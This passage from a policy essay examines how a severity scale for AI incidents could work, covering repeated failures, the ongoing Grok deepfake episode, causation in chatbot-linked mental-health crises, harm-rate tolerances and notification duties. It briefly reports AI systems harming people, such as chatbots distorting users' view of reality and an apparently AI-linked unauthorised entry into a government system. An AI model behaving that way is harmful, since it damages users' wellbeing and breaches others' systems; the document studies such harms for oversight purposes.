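A reactor or an aircraft fails in one place, but the same AI failure can occur thousands of times in a day because every copy of a model has the same flaw. The AI Incident Database records one incident for each distinct failure and lists notable repetitions as variants. An official scale would need a fixed counting rule of this kind before it could set thresholds, because the severity level can depend on how raters count repeated failures.

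Many AI harms also lack a clear start or end. X limited image editing to paying users on 9 January 2026 and restricted the undressing of real people five days later. Yet IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the service. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) was still waiting in December to see whether the European Commission's investigation would lead to real enforcement. A rating from January would cover only the start of this episode, so raters need to state the period each rating covers.

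Causation is harder to establish for an AI incident than for a nuclear accident. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, and there may be no way to tell when one person has a breakdown after months of conversations with a chatbot. Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect across a population. Suppose that 12 in every 10,000 users of a chatbot need hospital care for a mental health crisis, compared with 10 in every 10,000 otherwise similar people who don't use it. The chatbot would account for about a sixth of the users' cases, although nobody could say which ones. Finding a similar comparison group is difficult, because people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

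The evidence is also scattered. Developers have the conversations, hospitals have the diagnoses, and companies that build products on a model may have information that neither of them has. When people run a model on their own machines, the developer sees nothing. Gomez and colleagues cite a finding that more than a third of recent incidents cannot be traced to a known developer. Automated monitoring does not supply all the missing evidence. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

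Finally, designers of an AI scale have almost no past disasters to calibrate it against, whereas the designers of the earthquake alerts had many. The upper levels of an AI scale are therefore guesses. Designers can do better where another field already keeps records. Abraham and colleagues suggest checking the severity of self-driving incidents against the crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. No comparable records exist for manipulation or emotional dependence.

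### Rates and tolerances

For harm that never stops, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate of harm instead of treating it as separate incidents. Banks and their regulators already treat card fraud this way. Some fraud happens every day, and they raise an alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and this rate could serve as a baseline. A random sample of a million users would then include 700 cases, and chance alone would typically move the count by about 26. A rise to 0.08% would add 100 cases, almost four times the typical chance variation, so OpenAI could detect it within a week.

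The rise would be harder to interpret, because a more sensitive detection tool would raise the rate even if nobody's health had changed. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw incident counts depend on the amount of use and people's willingness to report, as well as on the harm per use. Using a rate corrects for the amount of use but not for changes in detection or reporting.

Developers' figures are not comparable either. Anthropic found severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a chatbot distorting a user's view of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. OpenAI counts users, while Anthropic counts conversations, and the two companies look for different problems. Gomez and colleagues therefore want common definitions first, continuous monitoring second and tolerances last.

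A tolerance can make existing harm look acceptable. If ChatGPT's users doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07%, more than a million people a week would show these signs without triggering an alert. A second limit, on the total number of people, would catch that. Who sets the baseline also matters, because a company that chooses its own can start from whatever rate its product already has. Despite these faults, tolerances are the best available way to grade a standing condition, since a severity level would be either permanently high or permanently ignored.

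### The case against one public scale

Some of these difficulties suggest that AI should not have a single public scale. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that putting deaths, distress and damage to democracy on one scale involves value judgements, and that thresholds favour harms that are easy to count. Publicly rating the UK test at level 1 would suggest that nothing important had happened, while rating it at level 4 would suggest a disaster. Sidhu and colleagues defend using several classification schemes because each is used to answer a different question, although they think legal definitions eventually have to be reconciled.

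The argument is persuasive against a single number that covers both actual and potential harm, but less so against publishing any number at all. Journalists will rank incidents anyway, and a level assigned by a published rule is easier to challenge than an adjective in a headline. A public level could show only actual harm, be labelled "provisional" until an outside body confirmed it, and appear above the profile.

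Such a level should not decide who hears about an incident. Countries must notify the IAEA of a nuclear accident if radioactive material could cross a border, whatever the accident's INES level. International aid agencies went further in 2018 and replaced three levels of emergency with a single decision on whether to scale up their response. If AI companies had a duty like the nuclear one to report any unauthorised entry into a government system, the Australian government could have learned of the Medicare breach in June, even if the breach had a public level of only 1 or 2.
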